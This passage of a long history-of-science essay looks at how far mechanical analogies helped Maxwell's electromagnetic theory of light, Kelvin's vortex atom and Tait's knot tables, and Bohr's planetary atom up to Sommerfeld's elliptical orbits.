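An elastic material also carries waves. If one shakes the end of a block of jelly from side to side, each slice drags the next one along, and a ripple travels through the block. The speed is the square root of stiffness divided by density. In the model the stiffness is 1/(4π²ε) and the density, in matching units, is μ/(4π²), so the speed of the waves is

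1/√(εμ)

Electrical measurements can supply this number. A physicist can measure a charge by its force on another charge at rest or by its magnetic effect as it flows. Each method gives its own unit of charge, and the ratio between the two units is a speed. In 1856 Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured this ratio using a Leyden jar, a glass jar that stores charge. Their result, which physics.info reproduces from Maxwell's later paper, was 310,740 kilometres per second. Maxwell took Hippolyte Fizeau's 1849 measurement of the speed of light as 314,858 kilometres per second. The two figures differ by only 1.3%, though they are about 4% and 5% higher than the modern value for the speed of light.

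Maxwell wrote that "we can scarcely avoid the inference" that light consists of waves in the medium that causes electricity and magnetism. Physicists who followed Augustin Fresnel already believed that an elastic ether carried light, so Maxwell could now argue that the same ether also caused electricity and magnetism.

| In electromagnetism | In Maxwell's model | In later physics |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field | spin of the cells | a field in its own right, with no spinning matter |
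| Electric field | elastic distortion of the cells | a field in its own right |
| Current in a metal | particles passing from cell to cell | a flow of electrons |
| Charge | surplus particles at the edge of an insulator | a basic property of particles such as the electron |
| Displacement current in a vacuum | particles shifting as the cells give way | a changing electric field, with nothing moving |

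Maxwell believed only part of this. He called the rolling contact between cells and particles "awkward" and said he was not proposing it as something that exists in nature. He also compared his mechanism to an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. But he thought that something probably rotates in a magnetic field and that the electromagnetic medium was real. By the definition used here, the particles that served as idle wheels were a fiction, and the rotating mechanical medium was a false analogy.

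### Whether the mechanism did any work

Chalmers (2001), in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*, argues that Maxwell succeeded in spite of his mechanical programme. He says Maxwell put displacement into the model for electrical reasons. Maxwell introduced it in 1862 as independent of any theory of the mechanism inside an insulator, and he credited Faraday and the Italian physicist Ottaviano Mossotti. In their picture, an electric force makes one side of each molecule positive and the other negative. Maxwell explained displacement in almost the same words two years later, and by then he had dropped the model.

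This is good evidence about insulators made of matter. It is weaker for empty space, which has no molecules to become positive on one side and negative on the other, as Mossotti's did. Light crosses empty space, so a theory of light needs the displacement current there too. Maxwell's elastic cells filled all of space, so they gave him something to displace even where there was no matter. He had also discussed insulators in 1856, when he already knew Faraday's ideas, without arriving at a displacement current.

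The historian Daniel Siegel, in a 1991 book on Maxwell's electromagnetism, argued that the model did lead Maxwell to his discovery. Nappo (2021), in *The double nature of Maxwell's physical analogies*, sets out Siegel's reasons. Maxwell's mechanical problem was that the particles could hardly keep rolling against the cells without losing energy unless the cells were elastic. He also had two electrical problems. The model left out charged bodies, and experimenters had tested Ampère's law only on closed circuits. Elastic cells helped with all three problems, and Siegel thinks this gave Maxwell confidence in them. His account explains why the new term appeared in 1862, when Maxwell was working on the mechanical model, and not earlier.

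It is harder to credit the model with predicting the speed of light. To calculate the stiffness, Maxwell had to decide how strongly the cells resist compression compared with distortion. He assumed that their elasticity comes entirely from forces between pairs of particles. If he had assumed they were like jelly, which is easy to distort but very hard to compress, the same measurements would have given a speed of about 180,000 kilometres per second. Chalmers concludes that the model predicts the speed of light only to within about a factor of two.

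Maxwell's calculation also contains an error of a factor of √2, as Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1902. Correcting it would have changed the calculated speed by at least 29% and spoiled the agreement to within 1.3%.

Duhem suspected that Maxwell had derived his equations with light already in mind and added the vortices as a cover. Chalmers once made a similar accusation. Maxwell told Faraday that he had derived the formulas in the country before he saw Weber's number, and Siegel believes him. If Maxwell's account is true, he did not adjust the cells to match the speed of light. But Siegel also found that Maxwell chose a detail of the model because he thought it would make the wave speed exactly equal to the ratio of the electrical units. A preference for a simple formula would explain both this choice and his failure to notice the slip.

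The model still came close to the right speed because ε and μ can be combined to give a speed in only one way, 1/√(εμ), apart from a numerical factor. Waves in almost any elastic medium with a stiffness set by ε and a density set by μ would therefore travel at this speed multiplied by a number not far from 1, such as 0.6 or 1.4. The details of the cells determined only that number, and Maxwell reached the correct value, 1, partly by choice and partly by mistake.

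Chalmers also objects, following the historian Joan Bromberg, that the model did not explain how electricity and magnetism could produce a wave. Maxwell calculated how fast a vibration would travel through an elastic material with the right properties, but did not show that a changing current would start one. The displaced particles did not produce a magnetic field in the way that such waves require. This is true of Maxwell's reasoning in 1862, but his equations were better than his interpretation of them. In empty space J is zero, and the two laws of the model together imply waves with speed 1/√(εμ). The elasticity of the cells, with its adjustable number, drops out.

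Maxwell told Faraday that there was now strong reason to believe that light and electromagnetism share a medium, "whether my theory is a fact or not". Scholars disagree about what kind of support he thought the model gave for this conclusion. Siegel thinks Maxwell was confident because he took the vortices seriously as a physical hypothesis. The philosopher Nancy Nersessian thinks he used the model only to suggest ideas, and held back from concluding that the two media were one. Nappo thinks Maxwell treated the analogy as evidence even though he did not take the mechanism literally.

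Nappo bases this on papers from around 1870 in which Maxwell sorted physical quantities into mathematical classes. Some quantities act along a line and others flow through an area, and some are straight in character while others are rotational. Heat and electricity are different, but if their quantities really belong to the same classes, what people know about one gives some reason to expect the same of the other. Nappo can therefore explain how Maxwell disowned the idle wheels but still trusted a conclusion he had reached with them.

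Maxwell spelled out these classes almost ten years after the vortex paper, so he may not have had them in mind in 1862. More seriously, the classes do not determine any numbers. A medium of jelly-like cells belongs to the same classes as Maxwell's but gives a speed 40% lower. His analogy may have given him a reason to expect some link between light and electricity, but it could not justify the close agreement that impressed him.

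On balance, Siegel has the better account of how Maxwell came to the displacement current, but Chalmers is right that the mechanism did not establish the theory of light. The idea of an elastic medium filling space probably helped Maxwell a lot, but the particular cells and wheels mattered much less.

### The theory without the model

In December 1861, before the last parts of the vortex paper were in print, Maxwell told a friend that he was trying to express everything known about electromagnetism "without the aid of hypothesis". The result was *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865). In it he wrote Ampère's law as

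∇ × H = j + ε ∂E/∂t

This is the equation of 1862 with one term moved to the other side, but its meaning has changed. In the model, the displacement current was a backward shift of particles that formed part of the current J. Now a changing electric field counts as a current in its own right, alongside the ordinary current j, and it produces magnetism as any other current does. A changing electric field therefore produces a magnetic field, and a changing magnetic field produces an electric one. Combining the two laws gives

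εμ ∂²B/∂t² = ∇²B

where B is μH. This is the equation of a wave with speed 1/√(εμ), and nobody has to choose a stiffness for the cells to get it. Maxwell also drew a conclusion that others could test. In a transparent material, the square of the refractive index, which measures how much light slows down, should equal the product of the material's electric and magnetic capacities.

The new term can also be derived without an ether. Charge is conserved, so current flowing onto a capacitor plate increases the charge there, and with it the electric field in the gap. Adding ε ∂E/∂t to the ordinary current makes the total current continuous across the gap. Maxwell gave a reason of this kind in his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* (1873), where he wrote of the "extreme difficulty" of reconciling the laws of electromagnetism with currents that are not closed. The finished theory therefore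 does not depend on the mechanical ether, whatever part the ether played in Maxwell's reasoning in 1862.

But Maxwell still used mechanical ideas in 1865. He described a medium that yields elastically and stores energy in both its motion and its distortion. He also used a new mechanical analogy, in which two wheels are geared to a heavy flywheel between them. A push on one wheel speeds up the flywheel and jolts the other wheel, much as a growing current in one wire drives a current in its neighbour. He treated Faraday's electro-tonic state as a kind of momentum, and a current appears in the second wire when this momentum changes. Nappo thinks Maxwell used the flywheel as evidence as well as illustration, since he went on to draw conclusions from it about the forces between magnets and currents.

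Maxwell later explained his general method with the example of a belfry. Bell-ringers in the room below hold ropes that lead up to machinery they cannot see. If they know how the machinery's energy depends on the positions and speeds of the ropes, they can work out how the ropes will move without knowing how the machinery is built. In electromagnetism, the ropes are the measurable currents and charges. But Chalmers points out that nobody had yet detected the displacement current, so it was like a rope that the ringers could not feel. Direct evidence came only with Heinrich Hertz's experiments, which ended with him producing radio waves in 1888.

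Other physicists came close to Maxwell's theory without his mechanical model. In 1857 Gustav Kirchhoff used Weber's theory of action at a distance to calculate that a signal in a wire with negligible resistance would travel at about the speed of light. In 1867 the Danish physicist Ludvig Lorenz published an electromagnetic theory of light based on electrical effects that take time to travel, with no mechanical ether. Physicists would probably have found the connection between light and electricity without Maxwell's vortices, though perhaps some years later and in a different form.

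### Why later ethers yielded less

The Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald extended Maxwell's theory by drawing on a different ether, that of his compatriot James MacCullagh. In 1839 MacCullagh had found equations for light that correctly described reflection, refraction, and the splitting of a ray in certain crystals. In 1879 FitzGerald replaced the optical quantities in these equations with electromagnetic ones and so brought reflection and refraction into Maxwell's theory, which Maxwell had not managed to do.

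This was a success for formal analogy, because MacCullagh's ether could not work as a mechanism. George Stokes had shown in 1862 that each part would have to resist being turned, even with nothing around it to push against. No known material behaves like that, and such an ether would violate the conservation of angular momentum. FitzGerald's translation did not remove the difficulty, but the equations were still useful.

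Other followers of Maxwell tried to include newly discovered effects by changing the formula for the ether's energy. In 1881 Richard Glazebrook added one term to it and accounted for Faraday's rotation of light, the change John Kerr had found in light reflected from a magnet, and the sideways voltage Edwin Hall had found in a conductor near a magnet. Chalmers shows that the ether had not led anyone to these discoveries, though the unification looks impressive. Faraday was looking for links among all the forces of nature. Kerr reasoned from known facts about magnets and reflection. Hall began with a puzzling passage in Maxwell's *Treatise*, and his result contradicted Maxwell's claim that a magnet leaves the distribution of a steady current unchanged. To fit Hall's effect into the theory, the Maxwellians had to assume that it occurs with displacement currents, although Hall had observed it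 only with ordinary ones.

Maxwell's model had been useful while an equation was incomplete. He knew which phenomena the model left out, and Weber and Kohlrausch had already measured the number he needed to compare it with light. By 1880 his followers had the equations, so an ether model consistent with them could add little. They still did not know how electricity is connected with matter, for instance why copper conducts and glass does not. Maxwell had assumed that matter alters the density and elasticity of the ether, but his theory gave no indication of how.

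Progress on that question came from the rival tradition on the Continent, where physicists thought of electricity as a substance that collects and flows. In 1878 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz supposed that matter contains vibrating particles with mass and charge, and used this idea to explain why glass bends different colours by different amounts. By the end of the 1890s experiments had shown that such particles, called electrons, exist. Physicists combined electrons with Maxwell's fields, and after Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905 they stopped looking for a mechanical ether beneath the fields.

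Chalmers does not think Maxwell was foolish to look for mechanical explanations. In the same years Maxwell helped explain heat as the motion of molecules, a mechanical theory that turned out to be right. But Maxwell disliked theories whose supporters could add a new force for each new fact, and the ethers of the 1880s came close to allowing this. He admired Thomson's idea that atoms are vortex rings because it left no such freedom, since the laws of the fluid fixed everything a ring could do once it was in motion.

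## How Kelvin's vortex atom failed in physics and started knot tables

By the 1860s chemists knew of about sixty elements. Atoms of the same element seemed to be identical, and none seemed to wear out. Many scientists pictured atoms as perfectly hard lumps. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought this picture explained nothing, since it accounted for the durability of matter by assuming durable atoms. In 1867 he proposed that an atom is a vortex in a fluid that fills all space. Maxwell had used vortices a few years earlier as a model of magnetism, but Kelvin thought his vortices might be matter itself. He took the mathematics from a study of ordinary fluids.

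### Why a vortex seemed indestructible

In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz worked out how rotation behaves in a frictionless, incompressible fluid. He traced *vortex lines*, which follow the axis of rotation from each small piece of fluid to the next. A thin bundle of these lines is a *vortex filament*, like the spinning core of a whirlpool. As Falconer (2019) explains in *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, Helmholtz proved that no part of such a fluid can start or stop rotating. A filament always consists of the same fluid and moves with it. Its strength, which is its cross-section multiplied by its rate of rotation, is the same along its whole length and never changes. If the flow stretches a filament to twice its length, the cross-section halves and the filament spins twice as fast.

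The filament lasts because there is no friction. The surrounding fluid can set a small ball of fluid spinning only by dragging on its surface, and that drag is friction. Without friction, the fluid can only press at right angles to the surface. On a ball, every such push points at the centre, so it cannot make the ball turn.

A vortex filament cannot fade out within the fluid, because its strength must be the same along its whole length. Helmholtz concluded that it must end at a boundary or close into a ring. A vortex line could also continue forever without closing, but physicists at the time generally accepted his conclusion.

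### Tait's smoke rings and Kelvin's atoms

Kelvin read Helmholtz's paper in 1859 but saw no connection with atoms until January 1867, when his friend Peter Guthrie Tait showed him smoke rings. Tait used a wooden box with a round hole in one side and a towel stretched across the opposite side. He filled the box with thick white smoke made from hydrochloric acid and ammonia. Each time he struck the towel, a whirling ring of smoke shot out of the hole. Two rings that met at an angle bounced apart, quivering like rubber. Smoke rings soon die away because air has friction, but Kelvin reasoned that a ring in a frictionless fluid would last for ever.

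He presented the theory to the Royal Society of Edinburgh that February, in *On Vortex Atoms* (1867).

| Property of atoms | Kelvin's explanation | His evidence in 1867 |
|---|---|---|
| They last for ever | a vortex in a perfect fluid cannot start or stop | Helmholtz's theorems |
| They belong to different elements | vortices form different knots and links | diagrams and wire models |
| They rebound from each other in a gas | vortex rings bounce | Tait's smoke rings |
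| They emit light of fixed colours | each vortex vibrates at fixed rates | a calculation for a straight vortex only |

The second row of the table also depends on Helmholtz's theorems. Since a filament always consists of the same fluid, it cannot pass through another filament or through itself. A knotted vortex therefore can never come undone, and two linked rings can never separate. Hot sodium vapour emits two almost identical shades of yellow, about equally bright. Kelvin doubted that a single ring could vibrate in two such similar ways, so he suggested that a sodium atom might be two rings joined like links in a chain.

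Maxwell admired the theory because it left its supporters nothing to adjust. In an 1875 encyclopaedia article, he pointed out that Kelvin's fluid had no properties except inertia, constant density and perfect mobility. He admitted that the mathematical difficulties were enormous, but wrote that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

The mathematician William Clifford objected that if each element was a different kind of vortex, something must have set at least 63 kinds going at the beginning, and the theory did not explain how. Kelvin did not see this as a weakness. He had said from the start that only an act of creative power could produce a vortex in a perfect fluid.

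### Why the rings could not be atoms

Helmholtz's theorems guarantee that the rotation continues, but not that the filament keeps its shape. Kelvin also needed the shape to last, because a vortex's vibration rates depend on it, and in his theory those rates determined the light an atom emits. A vortex that writhed into an ever longer tangle would emit different light, even though it was still the same knot.

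Kelvin tried for about twenty years to prove that vortex rings are stable. According to Falconer, he could settle only the simplest case, a single straight column. He also argued that a flow is stable if its energy is at a maximum or a minimum, as a marble is stable at the bottom of a bowl. But a ring's energy is at a saddle point, which is lowest in one direction and highest in another, so he could not use this argument to show that rings are stable. In a 1904 footnote, he wrote that after many years of failure he had concluded that the ring was "essentially unstable". Helge Kragh's *The Vortex Atom* (2002) dates his loss of faith to about 1887.

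In 1973 Sheila Widnall and J. P. Sullivan proved that a vortex ring is "almost always unstable". They calculated what happens to small waves running round the ring. If the core of the ring is extremely thin, a first approximation shows the waves neither growing nor dying away. A better approximation, which takes more account of the core's thickness, shows that some of them grow. The fluid in their calculation has no friction, so Kelvin's rings would have broken up even in the perfect fluid he had imagined to remove the obvious difference between smoke rings and atoms.

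Molinari uses this calculation to explain why the analogy failed. In his view, an analogy fails when the model can't serve its purpose without one of its simplifying assumptions. Kelvin wanted to explain why atoms last indefinitely, but his rings seemed to last that long only if he treated their cores as extremely thin. The same instability isn't a problem for a theory of smoke rings, which only have to last a few seconds.

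This explains well why the vortex atom could not have worked, but it only partly explains why physicists gave it up. As Molinari acknowledges, Kelvin had no full proof of instability, and the theory had other problems. Nobody could derive gravity from vortices, though Tait himself had said that the theory must be abandoned if it could not explain gravity. In 1877, Maxwell found a problem with heat. According to the theory of gases, molecules share their energy equally among all the ways they can move. A vortex can vibrate in infinitely many ways, so the vibrations would absorb any heat supplied, and the gas would never get warmer. Yet Kelvin needed these vibrations to explain the light that atoms emit.

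### Whether the theory left too little or too much to adjust

Kragh thinks the theory failed mainly because it made no progress. He says it was so flexible that it "explained too much – and therefore too little". It could in principle explain the weight of a chlorine atom, for example, but could have explained any other weight just as well. In 1883 William Hicks introduced vortices with hollow cores, which could vibrate in enough ways to match almost any feature of a spectrum. In 1896 George Francis FitzGerald calculated that, under the theory, an atom of mercury, about 200 times as heavy as one of hydrogen, should take up about 2,800 times as much space. Experiments contradicted this, but he suggested thicker rings, or vortices shaped like spheres or worms, rather than reject the theory.

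Both men can be right, although this seems to be the opposite of what Maxwell admired. Maxwell was talking about the laws of the fluid, which determined what a given vortex would do but not which vortices existed, how thick they were or how fast they spun. Newton's law of gravity likewise determines a planet's orbit but not how many planets there are. This freedom does little harm in astronomy because people can see the planets. Nobody could see a vortex atom, and the equations were too hard for anyone to calculate a particular knot's spectrum and compare it with an element's. Physicists could therefore choose whatever vortex they needed with little risk of contradiction.

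Hicks also gave up uniform density, one of the features Maxwell had praised, by allowing hollows or dense cores in the fluid. Kragh's criticism therefore applies best to the versions of the 1880s and 1890s. Kelvin's original ring was less flexible, and it lacked the stability the theory required.

### What physicists kept

Kelvin's work on vortices produced a theorem that is still basic to the study of fluids. Take any closed loop of fluid particles and add up the flow along it:

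Γ = ∮ v · dl

Here v is the velocity of the fluid, dl is a short step along the loop, and ∮ means summing around the whole loop. Kelvin called Γ the *circulation*, and in 1869 he proved that in a frictionless fluid of constant density it stays the same as the loop moves with the fluid and changes shape. Helmholtz's theorems all follow from this. The proof is about fluids, so it holds even though atoms are not vortices.

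The vortex atom also gave J. J. Thomson, who was not related to Kelvin, a method for his later work on atomic structure. In a prize essay of 1882 he calculated which arrangements of several vortices would be stable, and in 1904 he adapted these calculations to an atom made of electrons. Kragh goes further and says that the vortex atom was indispensable to Thomson's discovery of the electron in 1897, but this is harder to establish because Thomson's paper of that year does not mention the vortex atom.

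A few later physicists returned to the idea that particles might be knots or twists in something continuous. Around 1960 Tony Skyrme, who acknowledged Kelvin's influence, described particles as solitons, which are lumps in a field that hold together as they move. In 1997 Ludwig Faddeev and Antti Niemi cited Kelvin and Tait in a paper on stable, knot-like structures in a field. These theories need no ether, and their knots do not represent chemical elements. Kelvin relied on the fluid's motion to preserve his rings, whereas the newer knots keep their shape because they have the lowest energy their knotting allows. Falconer reports Keith Moffatt's suggestion that Kelvin might have done better with magnetic fields, in which stable knots do exist.

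### From atoms to a table of knots

Tait became interested in knots because of a difficulty with the theory. A simple vortex has only a few slow vibrations, but many elements emit light of many colours. Tait inferred that the atoms of these elements must be complicated knots. In 1877 he asked what had become of the simpler knots, and why there were not many more elements. To get further, he needed to know how many different knots there are.

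In mathematics a knot is a closed loop. The simplest one, the *trefoil*, is an overhand knot tied in a piece of string with the ends joined. A *knot diagram* is a flat drawing of the loop, with a gap in the lower strand wherever one strand passes over another. The usual drawing of a trefoil has three of these *crossings*. Two diagrams show the same knot if someone could move the string from one position to the other without cutting it. Adding a twist to a trefoil gives a drawing with four crossings, but the knot is still a trefoil.

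Showing that two knots are different is much harder, because failing to turn one into the other may only mean that nobody has found the right moves. Mathematicians later found ways to prove the difference, one of which is to colour the arcs of a knot's diagram using up to three colours. The arcs at each crossing must be either all the same colour or all different, and the diagram must use at least two colours. The gaps in the trefoil diagram divide it into three arcs, which all meet at every crossing, so colouring them red, blue and green satisfies both rules. A plain circle is a single arc, so it can have only one colour. Moving the string never changes whether such a colouring is possible, so nobody can turn a trefoil into a plain circle.

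Tait had no test of this kind, but he spent about ten years on his list, which went up to ten crossings, according to the exhibition page *Kelvin's Vortex Theory of the Atom*. The number of knots grows quickly with the number of crossings. If mirror images count as one knot, there is one knot with three crossings, one with four, two with five, three with six and seven with seven, but 165 with ten.

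He relied on what *Graphs and links* describes as working assumptions. They concern *alternating* diagrams, in which the string goes over and under by turns, and which contain no crossing that a simple twist would remove. Tait assumed:

1. Such a diagram has the fewest crossings possible for its knot.
2. Any two such diagrams of the same knot have the same *writhe*. To find the writhe, one follows the string round and counts +1 for each crossing where the lower strand passes from right to left under the upper one, and −1 where it passes from left to right.
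3. One can turn any such diagram into any other of the same knot by *flypes*. In a flype, one turns part of the knot over, which removes a crossing on one side of that part and makes one on the other.

These conjectures remained unproved for about a century. In 1984 Vaughan Jones discovered a way of assigning a polynomial to every knot, which comes out the same whichever diagram one starts from. For one form of the trefoil it is

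V(t) = t + t³ − t⁴

The powers of t run from 1 to 4, a span of 3. Louis Kauffman, Kunio Murasugi and Morwen Thistlethwaite used the polynomial to prove the first conjecture in 1987. *A survey on the Turaev genus of knots* (2014) explains that the span is never larger than the number of crossings in a diagram, and that the two are equal for the alternating diagrams Tait had in mind. So the trefoil cannot be drawn with fewer than three crossings. The polynomial for its mirror image has negative powers instead, so the two trefoils are different knots.

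William Menasco and Thistlethwaite announced a proof of the third conjecture in 1991. Their proof combined geometry with results about the new polynomials. Kindred's *A geometric proof of the flyping theorem* (2020) gave the first proof that uses geometry alone. The second conjecture follows from the other two, according to *Alternating Knots* (2019).

Tait's instincts were less reliable for knots that have no alternating diagram. Two diagrams of such a knot can have different writhes even when both have the fewest possible crossings. For many years the tables listed one knot twice without anyone noticing, and *Tait's conjectures and odd crossing number amphicheiral knots* (2007) suggests that belief in Tait's conjecture may have been the reason.

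### What the tables owed to the atom

The study of knots began before Kelvin. In 1833 Carl Friedrich Gauss wrote down a formula for the number of times two closed curves wind round each other, and his former student Johann Listing discussed knots in an 1847 work. Tait started thinking seriously about topology, the mathematics of shapes that can stretch and bend, around 1870, partly because of Helmholtz's paper and his interest in quaternions.

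The mathematics never relied on the vortex atom as an assumption. Kragh notes that the second and third parts of Tait's work on knots, published in 1884 and 1885, do not mention it.

Unlike Gauss and Listing, Tait needed a complete list of knots. If each element was a knot, a knot missing from the list might be a missing element, and a knot listed twice would spoil the comparison with the elements. This gave him a reason to begin a long and tedious classification when few mathematicians were interested in knots. Mathematicians would probably have studied knots without the vortex atom, but it is hard to see who else would have started counting them in the 1870s.

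## Why Bohr's planetary atom gave correct spectral lines from wrong orbits

Nobody managed to calculate an element's spectrum from Kelvin's vortices, although physicists had measured spectra very precisely. Glowing hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, which show up as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. In 1885 the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer found a formula for the visible lines. In its later form it is

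1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/n²)

where λ is the wavelength, n is 3, 4, 5 and so on, and R, the *Rydberg constant*, is about 109,700 per centimetre. The formula was extremely accurate, but for almost thirty years nobody could explain it.

Bohr explained it in 1913 with his planetary model of the atom, and physicists still use the energies he calculated.

### Saturn's rings and the solar system

In 1904 the Japanese physicist Hantaro Nagaoka compared the atom to Saturn, with a heavy, positively charged ball as the planet and a ring of electrons as its rings. Maxwell had shown in the 1850s that a ring of many small bodies can be stable if the planet is heavy enough, and Nagaoka hoped that small vibrations of the electron ring would account for spectral lines. But electrons repel each other, unlike the pieces of Saturn's rings, which attract. Critics soon argued that the repulsion would break up the ring,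 and Nagaoka gave up the model within a few years.

Ernest Rutherford had better evidence for a heavy centre. When his colleagues in Manchester fired alpha particles (fast, positively charged particles from radioactive substances) at thin metal foil, a few bounced back. He concluded in 1911 that an atom's positive charge and most of its mass sit in a tiny nucleus, because only a concentrated charge could repel the particles that strongly. *The Structure of the Atom* describes how Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden then counted many thousands of particles at different angles. The count fell by a factor of 200,000 between 5 and 150 degrees, as Rutherford's theory predicted.

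In the planetary analogy, the nucleus corresponds to the sun, the electrons to planets and electric attraction to gravity. Both forces weaken with the square of the distance, so the mathematics of planetary orbits carries over. But according to Maxwell's theory, a charge emits electromagnetic waves whenever it changes speed or direction, and an orbiting electron constantly changes direction. It would lose energy and spiral inwards, and a hydrogen atom would collapse in about 16 trillionths of a second. The electron would circle faster and faster as it fell, so it would emit a continuous range of frequencies instead of sharp lines. Planets also lose energy, as gravitational waves, but far too little to change their orbits noticeably.

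In *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, Bohr (1913) pointed out another difficulty. A planet can orbit at any distance from the sun, but hydrogen atoms all seem to be the same size. The charges and masses of the particles cannot determine a length by themselves, but they can together with Planck's constant h, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the radiation from hot bodies.

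### From angular momentum to the red line of hydrogen

Bohr kept the orbits but added rules that no planet obeys:

1. An electron can remain only in certain *stationary states*, and while it is in one it does not radiate. Ordinary mechanics describes its motion there.
2. An electron emits light when it passes from one stationary state to another. Ordinary mechanics does not describe the passage. The frequency of the light is the energy lost divided by h.
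3. In a circular stationary orbit, the electron's angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π.

The third rule was a simple way to restate a condition on the electron's energy that Bohr had reached by a different method. He wrote that there could be "no question of a mechanical foundation" for his calculations.

Suppose an electron of mass m and charge e moves at speed v in a circle of radius r around a nucleus with Z units of charge. The electric attraction has to supply the force that holds it in the circle, so

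mv²/r = kZe²/r²

where k is the constant in the law of electric force. The third rule adds

mvr = nh/2π

where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Eliminating v gives the permitted radii:

r = n²h²/(4π²kmZe²)

The energy of the electron is its kinetic energy, kZe²/2r, minus kZe²/r for the attraction. This comes to −kZe²/2r, and putting in the permitted radii gives

E = −2π²k²mZ²e⁴/(n²h²) = −13.606 Z²/n² electronvolts

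An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt. The energies are negative because it takes energy to pull the electron free.

For hydrogen Z is 1, so the third level is at −1.5117 electronvolts and the second at −3.4014. An electron that falls from the third to the second gives up 1.8897 electronvolts. Light of that energy has a wavelength of 1,239.84/1.8897, or 656.1 nanometres, which is red. Houston measured the line in the 1920s and reported in *A spectroscopic determination of e/m* that it has two components very close together, at 656.271 and 656.285 nanometres. Most of the difference between the calculated and measured wavelengths disappears if the calculation includes the motion of the nucleus and the slightly shorter wavelength of light in air.

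With the constants available in 1913, Bohr's formula gave a value for the Rydberg constant about 6% below the measured one, which was within the uncertainty of those constants. He could also explain why physicists had seen only 12 of Balmer's lines in laboratory tubes, while astronomers had seen 33 in the light of some stars. Lines with high n come from very large atoms, which have enough room only in a very thin gas.

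### Which steps needed the orbits

Rutherford saw how far Bohr's rules departed from the motion of planets. *The Early Reception of Bohr's Atomic Theory (1913-1915)* (Kragh, 2010) quotes a letter Rutherford wrote before Bohr's paper appeared. The frequency of the emitted light depends on the electron's final state, so Rutherford thought one would have to assume that the electron "knows beforehand where it is going to stop". The physicist James Jeans said the only justification so far for Bohr's assumptions was "the very weighty one of success".

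Bohr also gave an argument that asks much less of the orbits. It takes Balmer's formula as given. Together with the second rule, the formula implies that the energy levels are −hcR/n², where c is the speed of light. For large n, a jump to the next level down therefore emits light with a frequency of about 2cR/n³. Experiments agreed with ordinary electrodynamics for slow vibrations, and in ordinary electrodynamics the frequency of the light equals the number of times the electron goes round per second. Ordinary mechanics relates that number to the energy, and it also varies as 1/n³. Setting the two frequencies equal makes n drop out and leaves

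R = 2π²k²me⁴/(h³c)

The circular orbits gave this same value. At n = 100, the light from a jump to the next level down has a frequency only 1.5% higher than the electron's orbital frequency before the jump. In a jump from the second level to the first, the light's frequency is three times the orbital frequency. The argument therefore relies on orbits only when they are huge, where ordinary mechanics is a good approximation according to modern quantum mechanics.

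The philosopher Peter Vickers, drawing on earlier work by Norton, has used this argument to explain Bohr's success without the small orbits, which accompany the result but are not needed to derive it. The drawback is that this derivation assumes Balmer's formula, whereas the derivation from angular momentum explains it.

Nagaoka and the English mathematician J. W. Nicholson both expected light to have the frequency of a mechanical vibration. Shortly before Bohr, Nicholson combined rings of electrons with Planck's constant and matched unexplained lines from nebulae and the sun's corona with great accuracy, but he attributed them to elements that nobody had found. Despite this close match, later physicists traced such lines to familiar elements, including oxygen and iron. Bohr credited Nicholson with seeing that angular momentum might be important, but objected that an electron whose frequency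 depends on its energy could not emit light of a single frequency, because its frequency would change as soon as it began to radiate.

### The test with ionised helium

In the 1890s Williamina Fleming and Edward Pickering, at Harvard, found a series of lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis. Every second line nearly coincided with a Balmer line, and the others fell between the Balmer lines. Astronomers attributed the series to hydrogen. In 1912 the English spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced such lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium.

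Bohr proposed that the lines came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. With Z = 2 all the energies are four times as large, so a fall to the fourth level gives

1/λ = 4R(1/4² − 1/n²) = R(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²)

For even n these are Balmer's wavelengths, and for odd n they are the lines in between. In September 1913 Evan Evans, who worked with Rutherford, supported Bohr by reporting that he had obtained the lines in helium so pure that it showed no hydrogen lines.

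Fowler objected that the measurements did not quite fit Bohr's formula, which made the constant for helium exactly four times the one for hydrogen. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, gives the measured ratio as 4.0016. Fowler wrote in *Nature* that the theory did not yet seem to give much reason to prefer helium to hydrogen.

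Bohr replied on 23 October 1913 in a letter to the same journal, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen*. In July he had assumed for simplicity that an electron's mass is negligible beside that of the nucleus, which amounts to holding the nucleus still. In fact both move around their common centre of mass, as the sun and a planet do. To allow for this, one replaces m in the formula with the *reduced mass*

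μ = mM/(m + M)

where M is the mass of the nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times, so the ratio becomes

4 × (1 + 1/1,836)/(1 + 1/7,294) = 4.00163

Fowler accepted the correction and told Bohr that the letter was a valuable addition to his paper. Bohr (1915), in *On the quantum theory of radiation and the structure of the atom*, compared the values without the factor of four, 1.000409 in theory and 1.000408 from Fowler's measurements.

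Correcting for the nucleus's motion was a de-idealisation rather than a patch, because it removed a simplification Bohr had stated in advance and left him no number to adjust. It also shows that the planetary analogy was useful, since the correction comes straight from the astronomy of two bodies. The correction belongs to the positive analogy because the same reduced mass appears in quantum mechanics. In 1914 Fowler reversed the calculation, using the spectra to find the ratio of the masses of the hydrogen nucleus and the electron. According to *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013), he got 1,836, the modern figure.

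### Sommerfeld's ellipses

In 1887 the American physicist Albert Michelson found that the red hydrogen line is double, but Bohr's formula gives only one line. The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld explained such narrow splittings, called *fine structure*, by carrying the analogy with the solar system further than Bohr had.

Planets move in ellipses, so Sommerfeld let electrons do so too. An ellipse involves motion around the nucleus and motion towards and away from it, and he quantised each:

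∮ p_φ dφ = n_φ h and ∮ p_r dr = n_r h

Here p_φ is the angular momentum, p_r is the momentum towards or away from the nucleus, and ∮ means adding up over a complete cycle. The whole numbers n_φ and n_r add up to Bohr's n. With an inverse-square force, all ellipses with the same long axis have the same energy, so the ellipses gave Bohr's levels again, which also explained why Bohr could get them from circles alone.

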